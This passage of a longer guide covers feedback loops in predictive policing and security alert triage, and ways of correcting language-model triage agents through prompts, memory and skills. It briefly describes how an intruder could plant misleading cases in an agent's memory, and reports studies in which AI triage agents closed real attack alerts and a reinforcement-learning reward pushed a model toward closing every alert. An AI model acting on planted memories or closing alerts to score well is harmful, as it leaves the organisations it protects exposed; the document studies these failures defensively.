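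Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the area with more crime gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the outcome depends on the initial record and on luck. With an initial record of 60 and 40, area A's long-run share would probably settle between 50% and 70%, and the software would never learn that each area should get half the patrols.

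However, the long-run result can take a very long time to reach. On the average path, area A's share in the example reaches 75% after about 2,000 days but 90% only after about 50,000, because each new discovery is a smaller part of a growing record. If the rates were 10% and 11% and each area started with 50 recorded crimes, moving from an even split to 55% would take about 19 years.

Software drifts from the correct patrol allocation much faster when it discards old crime records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, and gave each recorded crime a 1% chance of disappearing from the data every day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting essentially all of them. Security teams often train on recent data because attacks change, which is sensible but makes their systems more vulnerable to this kind of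 loop.

### Correcting the additions

The paper's remedy is to discard some discoveries before the software counts them. It keeps a discovery in A with probability n_B ÷ (n_A + n_B) and one in B with probability n_A ÷ (n_A + n_B), so the area with more patrols loses a larger share of its discoveries.

| | Area A | Area B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a patrol | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a patrol discovers a crime | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
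| Expected additions, uncorrected | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| Chance of keeping a discovery | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Expected additions, corrected | 0.072 | 0.048 | 1.5 |

The correction changes the software's inputs, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues tried it on a simulation of PredPol, a widely used American system, the predictions stayed close to the correct shares, though still noisy.

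In the example, the correction discards 54% of discoveries. Keeping them all and dividing each by the chance of a patrol in its area has the same effect on average, since 0.18 ÷ 0.6 is 0.3 and 0.08 ÷ 0.4 is 0.2. A team can use the same weighting for audits, and it likewise can't help with an area that gets no patrols.

The urn model also counts the crimes that officers find but not the patrols that find nothing. Most security teams record dismissals as well as confirmations, so they can calculate how many threats they find per review, and extra reviews in one place don't by themselves raise that rate. The loop is most dangerous when engineers train on confirmed threats alone, or when the system stops sending some kinds of event for review.

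### What public reports change

The model favours the software by assuming that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go and that the true rates never change. The second assumption also excludes *deterrence*, the possibility that patrols prevent crime, even though preventing crime is the main reason for sending them. If patrols in A prevented enough crime, officers would find less there and the loop would weaken.

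So far the record contains only crimes that officers discover. Ensign and colleagues also include crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. The table applies the paper's formula to the same two areas, assuming residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. The correct share for area A is 60%.

| Weight given to officers' discoveries | Discoveries as a share of the record | Long-run share of patrols in area A |
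|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 5% | 61% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 90% | 84% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Public reports keep the loop from running away completely, but a permanent error remains, which is small when officers discover few of the recorded crimes. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, while officers at the scene report about 6%. The loop may therefore be weak for burglary, but it should be much stronger for drug possession, which usually has no victim to call the police.

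### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation of the loop was about drug crime. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's police records with estimates of where drug users lived, which they derived from a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but found about 200 times as many drug arrests in some largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in other areas.

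Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, without any feedback.

One simulation tested for feedback by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever a predictive policing algorithm sent them, and adding those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted places and the rest. This shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but because the 20% was assumed, the simulation can't show how strong the loop is in a real city.

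PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a good reason not to apply the Oakland figures to PredPol's customers, but PredPol is also conceding that the choice of data matters. Other critics said that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. She also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey estimates. This is correct, because the simulation added its extra crimes to the police data.

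### A field trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined real patrols in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps of 20 small areas to target for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. On randomly assigned days an algorithm chose the areas, and on the other days a human analyst did. Officers didn't know which had drawn the map.

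The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when the analyst did, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the target areas (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on those days, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% in the algorithm's areas compared with 14.9% in the analyst's.

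This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests much more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that arrests were fair, because the analysts' patrols could have been just as biased. The department's data also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge both limits and disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol.

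The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop that builds up over time. Days using the analysts' maps alternated with days using the algorithm's, so any gradual distortion of the crime records would probably have affected both. Adjusting arrests for reported crime could also hide some of the effect if extra patrols led to more recorded crimes.

Patrols don't always lead to arrests, however. In another trial, in Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), so a feedback loop that relied on arrests would have had almost no data from those patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes the trial, notes that reports of the crimes it targeted depend less on police presence than reports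 of other crimes do.

Longer simulations suggest that human planners can have the same problem as prediction software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, replayed 300 days of crime records from Baltimore and let each day's patrols affect which crimes the police learned about. They compared PredPol with the simpler maps of past crime that many forces used before it. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate on average. Some versions of both methods sent more officers to white neighbourhoods than to Black ones, the opposite of the Oakland result.

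The Baltimore study concludes that PredPol amplified bias faster, but this depends on the measure. In five of the eight scenarios, the racial gap in average police numbers changed fastest with the map of the previous month's crimes. The study also replays a fixed set of crimes, so it leaves out any deterrent effect of policing. The direction and speed of a loop probably depend on the place and the data, so a police force can't assume that another city's results apply to it.

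### When some victims don't call the police

Residents can report a burglary without a patrol nearby, but relying on public reports works as a remedy only if victims in different areas are equally likely to report crimes. If residents report 20% of crimes in area A and 30% in area B, true crime rates of 0.3 and 0.2 both become reported rates of 0.06. The two areas will look equally safe in the record, and correcting the data on crimes that officers discover won't change that.

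Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey of about 10,000 people there, the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes that matched the survey, deleted those that victims would not have reported, and trained a PredPol-like model on the rest. Each day, the model picked the 50 grid squares with the most predicted crime.

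| District | Victims as a share of residents | Crimes that victims report | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% |

Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the city, but because few of them reported the crime, the model predicted only a fifth of its hot spots. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, the true crime rate had to be 2.7 times as high as in Kennedy for the model to select a square. The simulation contained no patrols that could affect the data, so these errors did not come from a feedback loop. They would persist through every round of retraining.

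Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within the district. Finding the right ones would require a reporting rate for every square, which would mean surveying hundreds of tiny areas separately.

A police force also cannot guess which areas report the smallest share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44% of assaults were reported when both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

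Companies also rely on reports from outside the detection system, such as employees' reports of suspicious emails. If the finance department reports nearly everything and the warehouse reports almost nothing, a detector trained on those reports will learn that attackers target the finance department more often.

### When operators learn the system's bias

A second feedback loop involves the operators who supply the verdicts. Automation bias can lead an operator to accept a wrong suggestion on one alert, but repeated exposure to the system's suggestions may also change how the operator judges later alerts, even before seeing a suggestion.

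*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with a total of 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

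The researchers trained a neural network on those judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". Because the labels were inconsistent and slightly biased, the more common label was a useful guess. The network reproduced a 3% bias when the labels were otherwise accurate, but when they were random with the same slight bias, it classified every set as "more sad". Inconsistent verdicts from operators can therefore lead a model to greatly amplify a small bias in them.

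Another group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answer was "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% of the time in the final block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they can't have been copying it.

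Other groups of 50 received answers from people instead of the network, or were told the wrong source for the answers. Effect sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, the change divided by a measure of how much results vary between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 0.84 |
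| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 0.49 |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 0.29 |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points, not significant | 0.10 |

Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI seem to have increased its influence. In a second task, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that consistently guessed too high made their estimates more biased (d = 0.28), and an accurate one made them more accurate (d = 0.32). Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had about the same measured influence.

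Glickman and Sharot's numbers shouldn't be applied to a security team, because they come from participants recruited online for tasks that took only a glance and required no expertise. An analyst who can check a login against a travel calendar has other evidence to rely on, and an experienced one may have firmer habits. The experiments also didn't test whether the bias lasts after people stop working with the AI.

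However, operators have more exposure than the participants in the main experiment, who saw 300 of the network's answers. The operators in the running example together handle 1,045 alerts a day. They seldom learn which dismissals were wrong, so they have little chance to unlearn a mistaken pattern. It's plausible that trained operators absorb some of a detector's bias, but none of these experiments included trained operators. The results for accurate algorithms suggest that operators who work with a good detector could also improve.

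If operators do learn the bias, asking for their verdict before showing the system's suggestion will prevent copying but not this slower influence. Hiding suggestions on half of the alerts won't reveal the influence, because operators will bring the same learned bias to both halves. A better check is to compare their verdicts on a random sample of cases with those of people who don't normally work with the system.

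### What a monitoring team can look for

Alerts may start to concentrate in fewer places or groups. Semsar and colleagues track the concentration of patrols with the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every area has the same number and approaches 1 when a single area has them all. If four offices each raise 250 alerts a week, the coefficient is 0. If one raises 700 and the others 100 each, it is 0.45. Offices differ in size and in how often attackers target them, so a change in the coefficient after retraining matters more than its level. Even then, the coefficient may rise because an attacker has moved to one office.

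Audits can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a company with two offices spends a month reviewing a random sample of events that scored just below the alert threshold, and finds 15 missed threats at each office. Over the next six months, the second office's share of alerts falls from 40% to 20%. If threats have moved away from that office, a second month-long audit should find fewer missed threats there. If it finds 30, the office's share of alerts probably fell because the detector has become worse at flagging threats there. A count of 15 would rarely double by chance, provided that the auditors selected and reviewed events in the same way both times.

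This comparison depends on the random selection. Data that people volunteer, such as crime reports, support a weaker check. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, and cautions that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of unreported crime. A warehouse that reports far fewer suspicious emails than similar warehouses deserves a closer look, but it may receive fewer of them.

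Rising agreement between operators and the system is harder to interpret, because it could come from either reinforcement of earlier choices or a better detector. Confirmed outcomes help to distinguish these causes. If operators in the running example gradually learn to distrust one harmless kind of login, and wrongly confirm 3% of harmless alerts instead of 2%, they will record more confirmations, but investigators will still find only 36 real threats a day among them. If the detector had improved, investigators should have found more real threats, or there should have been fewer false alarms.

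Seeded cases would detect that change slowly, because the team would need about 3,800 harmless test cases before the change and as many after it to distinguish 2% from 3% reliably. Investigators would see false confirmations rise from about 140 a week to 210, so a week of fully investigated cases from each period would be enough. The team should compare cases of the same age, because investigations take time and recent confirmations would otherwise always seem to include fewer real threats than old ones.

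## Turning corrections into instructions for language-model agents

Retraining a detector takes thousands of verdicts, but an analyst can correct a language-model agent with one sentence. The agent combines a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with tools for searching logs and looking up addresses. It reads an alert, gathers evidence, and either closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. Its verdict depends partly on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and partly on the text it receives with the alert. A team can therefore correct the agent by changing that text, without changing the weights.

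Corrections can go into three kinds of text. A *prompt* is an instruction the agent receives with every alert. A *memory* is a store of past cases or short lessons, and software picks the ones that resemble the new alert. A *skill* is a document of rules and steps for one kind of work, such as checking suspicious emails.

| Where the correction goes | When it takes effect | Can people trace a verdict to it? | What it affects | How to undo it |
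|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | On the next alert | Partly: they can read the wording but can't be sure which sentence mattered | Every alert | Restore the old wording |
| Memory | On the next similar alert | Yes, if the software logs which entries it supplied | Alerts that the software considers similar | Delete the entry |
| Skill | Once someone has rewritten and tested the document | Partly, as with a prompt | One kind of alert | Restore the old version |
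| Weights | After training and testing | Hardly at all | Every alert, including kinds that the training data lacked | Reload the old model, losing every other correction from the same training |

Text is quicker to change and easier to inspect, but a reader can't tell from a rule how the agent will apply it. The language model may extend the rule to cases that its author never considered. Deleting a bad rule doesn't undo its earlier effects, because alerts that the agent closed under it stay closed unless someone reopens them.

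### How suppliers store analysts' feedback

Microsoft sells an agent that triages alerts in its Defender security software. An analyst who disagrees with one of its verdicts can change the classification and type a reason. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software keeps that reason only for auditing unless the analyst selects a separate option to teach the agent. When the analyst selects that option, the software turns the reason into a lesson, checks that it is relevant and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback, and shows the analyst a preview. If the analyst saves the lesson, the agent stores it in memory and uses it as supporting evidence on similar alerts.

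This separation is sensible, since the reason for one verdict may be a poor rule for later ones. The feature covers only alerts about emails and collaboration tools, although the agent also triages some alerts about logins and cloud computers. Analysts with the same permissions as the agent can teach it, but only a security administrator can reject feedback. Adding a lesson is therefore easier than removing one, so old lessons may pile up, as exclusions did in public detection rules. The steps for saving a lesson do not include setting an expiry date.

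Google also collects feedback on its triage agent, and its *Monitor alerts on the Triage Agent dashboard* lists "User feedback metrics" among the dashboard's sections. These metrics can show engineers where analysts are unhappy, but displaying them doesn't change the agent's next verdict.

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes how Elastic, another security company, gives the agents in its own security operations center past cases instead of lessons. When a rule raises an alert, software collects the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the past 30 days, with their verdicts and notes. One agent looks for patterns in these cases, including the AI's earlier mistakes, and a second investigates the new alert and gives a verdict. Agreement between the AI's verdicts and analysts' closing reasons rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic also gave the agents instructions for each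 rule and information about employees, so past cases explain only part of the rise.

This figure, which the company calls "correctness", measures how often the AI and analysts agree, and its meaning probably changed as it rose. When it was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries, so their verdicts were fairly independent of the AI. By the time it reached 92%, they were reading the summaries before closing cases, so they may have agreed in some cases because they deferred to the AI. The figure also depends on the mix of alerts. In the running example, an agent that called every alert harmless would agree with operators 94.6% of the time, because they dismiss 989 of 1,045 alerts.

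Elastic has since added a button that closes a case as "AI Correct" and fills in the closing notes. This saves analysts time but makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing. The pattern-finding agent is also prompted to treat analysts' verdicts as the truth. Suppose an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert. The agent reads that case and suggests dismissing the next similar alert, and a busy analyst clicks the button. The second dismissal then becomes evidence for a third, so the mistake can last much longer than the 30 days each case stays in memory. An intruder could also exploit this by planting misleading cases. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns that planted memories can influence an agent's later reasoning.

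### Rewriting an over-broad lesson

Suppose an agent escalates a night-time login by a supplier that maintains a company's heating system. The analyst knows about the maintenance visit, dismisses the alert and writes, "Logins from this supplier are harmless." That is true of the login in question, but an intruder who stole the supplier's password would also log in as the supplier. A better lesson covers only what the analyst knows:

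| | First version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Logins from this supplier | Logins by one maintenance account, from the supplier's office network to the heating server, between 1 and 3 a.m. on Tuesdays |
| Instruction | Treat as harmless | Close if the session only installs updates, and otherwise escalate |
| Reason | None | The contract schedules this work, and the facilities manager confirmed it |
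| Expiry | None | 31 December, when the contract ends |

If the supplier's accounts raise 60 alerts a quarter and 52 of them come from the Tuesday visits, the first version would close all 60, while the rewritten version would close 52 and leave eight for an analyst. At five minutes each, the analyst would spend 40 minutes a quarter on those eight, which are the alerts most likely to reveal a stolen password.

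The reason lets a later reader check whether the lesson still holds. If the supplier moves the visits to Thursdays, someone can correct the hours instead of guessing why the lesson mentions Tuesdays. The expiry date is there in case nobody remembers to check.

A lesson is like a suppression rule, except that a language model decides when it applies, and the model might also apply it to a different supplier. The team should therefore have ordinary software check the account, network, hours and expiry date, and give the agent the lesson only when all of them match. The agent would then only have to judge whether the session did anything besides install updates.

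Microsoft also advises including specific details in feedback. It warns that the lesson "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" could make the agent flag too many emails. Analysts would soon notice that mistake because the flagged emails would fill their queue. But if an over-broad lesson makes the agent treat something as harmless, analysts may never see the alerts the agent closes.

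### How REFINE rewrites a skill

An analyst who writes one lesson can't easily tell how it will affect hundreds of other alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes a whole skill from past verdicts and tests each revision. The researchers, from the Chinese technology company Baidu and East China Normal University, used alerts from a large company's SOC. For each of four kinds of alert, they collected 100 alerts for development and 150 later ones for testing.

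A language model first reads the entire development set, including analysts' verdicts, and writes an initial skill. The agent then triages alerts using that skill, and the software selects batches of five alerts to guide revisions. It prioritizes threats that the agent closed, then harmless alerts that it escalated, then alerts that it judged correctly. The model reads the agent's reasoning and the errors in the batch, then revises the skill up to three times. The system keeps a revision only if recall on the batch doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.

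If the agent catches every threat in the batch with a revised skill, the software tries that skill on all 100 alerts. It keeps some skills that miss a threat there for further revision, since one more rule might fix them. But once it reaches the limit of 1,000 trial verdicts, it rejects every skill that misses a threat in the development set and chooses the most accurate of the rest. If none passes, human analysts continue to triage all the alerts.

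One run, on alerts about stolen login credentials, shows why the software tests each revision on the full set. The first skill caught all eight threats but escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts. A revision that treated certain familiar programs as safe raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but missed two threats. Two further revisions classified all five alerts in their batches correctly but were only 21% and 22% accurate on the full set. The most accurate skill reached 94% but missed one threat, so the system selected a skill with 91% accuracy that missed none.

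### Results on later alerts

Chen and colleagues compared REFINE with the same agent without a skill and with two general methods for improving an agent's instructions. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that do best on different cases. ACE keeps adding rules to a playbook. Neither method requires the agent to catch every threat.

Each cell below gives the share of threats the agent caught, then the share of harmless alerts it closed. The second figure is calculated from the accuracy and recall the researchers report. All results are averages over three runs.

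| Test set of 150 alerts | Threats | No skill | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 97.7% / 11% | 84.7% / 63% | 84.3% / 62% | 100% / 34% |
| Suspicious programs running on a computer | 60 | 77.3% / 68% | 49.0% / 89% | 58.0% / 87% | 80.7% / 76% |
| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 82.7% / 51% | 49.0% / 93% | 91.7% / 80% | 100% / 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% / 88% | 93.3% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 98% |

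REFINE caught every threat in three of the four tests, but its caution left many harmless alerts open. It closed only about a third of the harmless phishing alerts and about half of the harmless credential alerts. The agent without a skill closed slightly more of the credential alerts. Most of the harmless credential alerts in the later period came from programs that were absent from the development set, such as newly installed security software. REFINE closed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. It did send unfamiliar alerts to people, whereas ACE missed threats in the same test.

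In the test with suspicious programs, REFINE's recall fell to 80.7%. Chen and colleagues stress that GEPA and ACE did much worse, at 49% and 58%. But the agent without any skill reached 77.3%, so REFINE's revision helped it catch only about two more of the 60 threats.

The chosen skill had caught all 40 threats in that development set. If the agent had a 19% chance of missing each threat, it would catch all of 40 new threats only about once in 5,000 attempts. The perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent would miss a new threat. Either the repeated revisions had fitted the skill too closely to those 40 cases, or the later threats were different.

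### What a perfect score leaves open

The test with five threats is also weak evidence, even though the agent caught all of them. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases. After n threats without a miss, the exact upper limit on the miss rate m, at 95% confidence, is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the miss rate, m, is about 45% for five threats, 15% for the 19 credential thefts and 4.4% for the 66 phishing emails. Repeating the test three times doesn't narrow these limits much, because each run used the same alerts. To show that the agent misses fewer than 1% of threats, a team would need to test it on about 300 new threats without a miss, and some SOCs won't see that many of one kind in years.

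A larger test would still contain analysts' mistakes, because its labels come from their everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate. Perfect recall therefore means that the agent escalated everything the analysts had escalated. In the running example, a skill that copied operators' verdicts perfectly would score 100% but close the nine real threats that they dismiss, so its true recall on the queue would be 80%.

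The strict rule can also preserve false alarms. If an analyst escalated a harmless backup, the rule would reject every skill that closed that alert. Chen and colleagues treat disagreements between analysts as differences in standards, not as errors. That is reasonable when analysts disagree about how much risk to accept, but not when one of them overlooked a log entry.

REFINE is designed to rewrite a skill already in use if a sample of the alerts that the agent has closed contains a missed threat, or if accuracy falls significantly, for example to more than two standard deviations below the recent average. In either case, the software collects a new development set from recent alerts and starts again.

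Starting again drops outdated lessons, such as a warning about an address that the firewall now blocks, but it could also drop a useful rule about an attack that hasn't happened lately. The first trigger depends on how many closed alerts people review. If the agent missed one threat a week and analysts rechecked a random tenth of its closures, they would take ten weeks on average to find a miss, even if they recognised every threat they rechecked. The researchers tested the skill on one later period but did not run this cycle of monitoring and rewriting.

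### When an agent closes real attacks

Simulations avoid the problem with analysts' labels because the researcher knows which events are attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees, using public descriptions of Google's systems. In one two-day test, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks. They raised 114 alerts, 59 of which contained evidence of an attack. An agent then decided which alerts analysts would see, using a general prompt and information about users and devices but no lessons from analysts' verdicts.

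| Agent | False alarms left per day | Alerts with attack evidence closed | Attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on closing alerts | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Without limits, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. Closing one such alert is less serious if another alert reveals the same attack, so Canale also counted the attacks whose alerts were all closed. In the limited version, the agent could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score was below 0.9.

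At the same rates, an agent would cut the running example's queue from 1,045 alerts to about 125 and raise precision from 4.3% to roughly 20%. Recall would fall from 90% to between 43% and 58%, before counting any operator mistakes. A manager who saw only the queue length and precision would think the agent had done very well.

The numbers come from a small test in which attacks were far more common than in a real company, but an experiment with recorded data found a similar weakness. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of organising an agent's investigation on 1,247 alerts. Of these, 225 were attack alerts, nearly all of them about scans of a website. Each approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

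Asking the agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one of the five methods, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. A new design, in which a separate agent challenges each decision and another judges the dispute, missed only 3.1% of attacks. That rate may be harder to match on more varied attacks, but the result suggests that a useful correction has to come from outside the reasoning that produced the mistake.

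### What training the weights changed

Canale also trained a much smaller model on 1,208 simulated alerts with known answers. *Supervised training* taught it to reproduce the right answers. *Reinforcement learning* then had it try different answers and gave it points for good ones. In a test with only kinds of attack it had seen in training, the model wrongly closed 27% of attack alerts after supervised training and 16% after reinforcement learning, compared with 45% for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite.

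Canale then repeated the training without ten of the 26 kinds of attack and tested the model on both familiar and unfamiliar ones:

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Two supervised passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

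Reinforcement learning made the model more prone to closing every alert. The scoring may explain why. The model gained one point for closing a false alarm and lost one for closing an attack. Sending an attack for review earned half a point, and sending a false alarm for review earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert shows an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is below 40%. By comparison, the costs in the running example justify an alert even when the chance of a threat is as low as 0.25%.

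Canale presents this explanation as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results, and each run learned from only a few dozen useful groups of examples. In supervised training, every example stated a confidence of 0.9, so the model learned to state 0.9 every time, and a limit based on its confidence no longer gave any protection.

The reward scheme changed how the model handled attacks that the training data didn't mention, and only a test on unfamiliar attacks revealed the damage. A bad sentence in a skill would have been easier to find, but REFINE's trouble with new programs shows that a written skill can also fail on unfamiliar cases. A team should test either kind of change on attacks that it left out of development.

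Restricting what the agent may decide also reduced the harm, but did not eliminate it. Canale built a complete system that sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated periods, the system detected 127 attacks, and for 102 of them analysts received an alert whatever the agent decided. The other 25 depended on the agent, Gemini 4, which left none of them without an alert. In three further periods, however, it left four attacks without one.

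### Corrections in a working SOC

People use an agent differently when they sign the final report themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations center for 14 months and built an AI companion there. The companion looks up evidence and drafts a report, but it can't close tickets or change other systems. During the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets that they chose themselves, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets.

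The researchers expected analysts to correct the companion in conversation, but analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 tickets. They were much more likely to change its standing instructions. Each analyst could save several prompts that set the order of an investigation, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. The researchers compared each draft with the analyst's final report and scored how much of the text survived:

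| Prompt | Tickets | Median similarity between draft and final report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

Analysts kept more of the drafts when they had written the prompt, but this doesn't show that the companion reached better verdicts. The revised default scored far higher than the original, though it changed only the layout. Analysts who chose to write a prompt may also have already liked the tool more.

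At first, the companion described its search results in words. Analysts were unwilling to accept these descriptions, which the model could have made up, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The analysts used the companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original pages, and use gradually rose to 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks.

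Analysts relied on the evidence in the companion's drafts more than on its judgement. They kept some or all of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%. In seven cases, they changed the verdict from malicious to benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear mistake by the companion and the other six matters of judgement. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from.

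The companion also labeled 38 alerts benign, and analysts changed none of those labels to malicious. It may have been right every time, or analysts may have deferred to it and missed an attack. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts weren't independent judges of its accuracy, so the study can't show which happened. One analyst told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." A blind review of a random sample of the 38 alerts would help show whether that confidence was justified.

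Some of the disagreements would make good lessons for the companion. It was unsure about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule about a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet through a tunnel. Analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but the companion had no way to look this up.

An analyst could add that fact to the prompt in a minute, but "tunnels are harmless here" would be as over-broad as the lesson about the heating supplier, and 15 harmless cases are compatible with a threat rate of up to 18%. A safer lesson would apply only to devices registered to students and expire at the end of the academic year. An analyst would still investigate tunnels from the university's own servers.

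## Testing, approving and reversing a change

Operators' verdicts can lead to a new threshold, a suppression rule, a retrained model or a lesson for an agent. The easiest way to test any of these changes is on the same verdicts, but a change then scores better for repeating the operators' mistakes. Suppose operators recognise 80 of 100 real threats. Model A has learned to copy the operators and flags exactly those 80. Model B flags the same 80 and 15 of the other 20. Neither flags anything harmless.

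| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, scored on operators' verdicts | 100% | 84% |
| Recall, scored on operators' verdicts | 100% | 100% |
| Precision, scored on an adjudicated set | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, scored on an adjudicated set | 80% | 95% |

When the test is scored against the operators' verdicts, the additional threats that B catches count as false alarms. No model can beat A on this test, so a team that relied on it would reject B, even though B catches 15 of the 20 threats the operators miss.

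An adjudicated set reveals the difference only if it contains threats that operators missed. If the team builds the set only by carefully rechecking confirmed alerts, both models will again have a recall of 100%. The set also needs rechecked dismissals and random audits of events that raised no alert. It must also be large enough, because a random ten of the 100 threats would have a one-in-five chance of including none of the 15 on which the models differ, and the models would then look identical.

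### From the first test to reversal

An adjudicated set can't show how a change will behave in use, so the team needs further checks before and after release.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adjudicated set | Models that copy operators' mistakes | Threats that careful reviewers also overlook |
| 2. Later data | Models that fit only past cases | Attacks that appear after the test |
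| 3. Results by group and site | Harm that an average hides | Groups that are too small to measure or that nobody records |
| 4. Silent running | Floods of alerts, broken data feeds, lost detections | How operators react to the new alerts |
| 5. Limited release | Confusion, deference, extra work | Rare failures and slow feedback loops |
| 6. Triggers fixed in advance | Decline that people might explain away | Anything that no trigger measures |
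| 7. Reversal | Harm that would otherwise continue | Harm already done |

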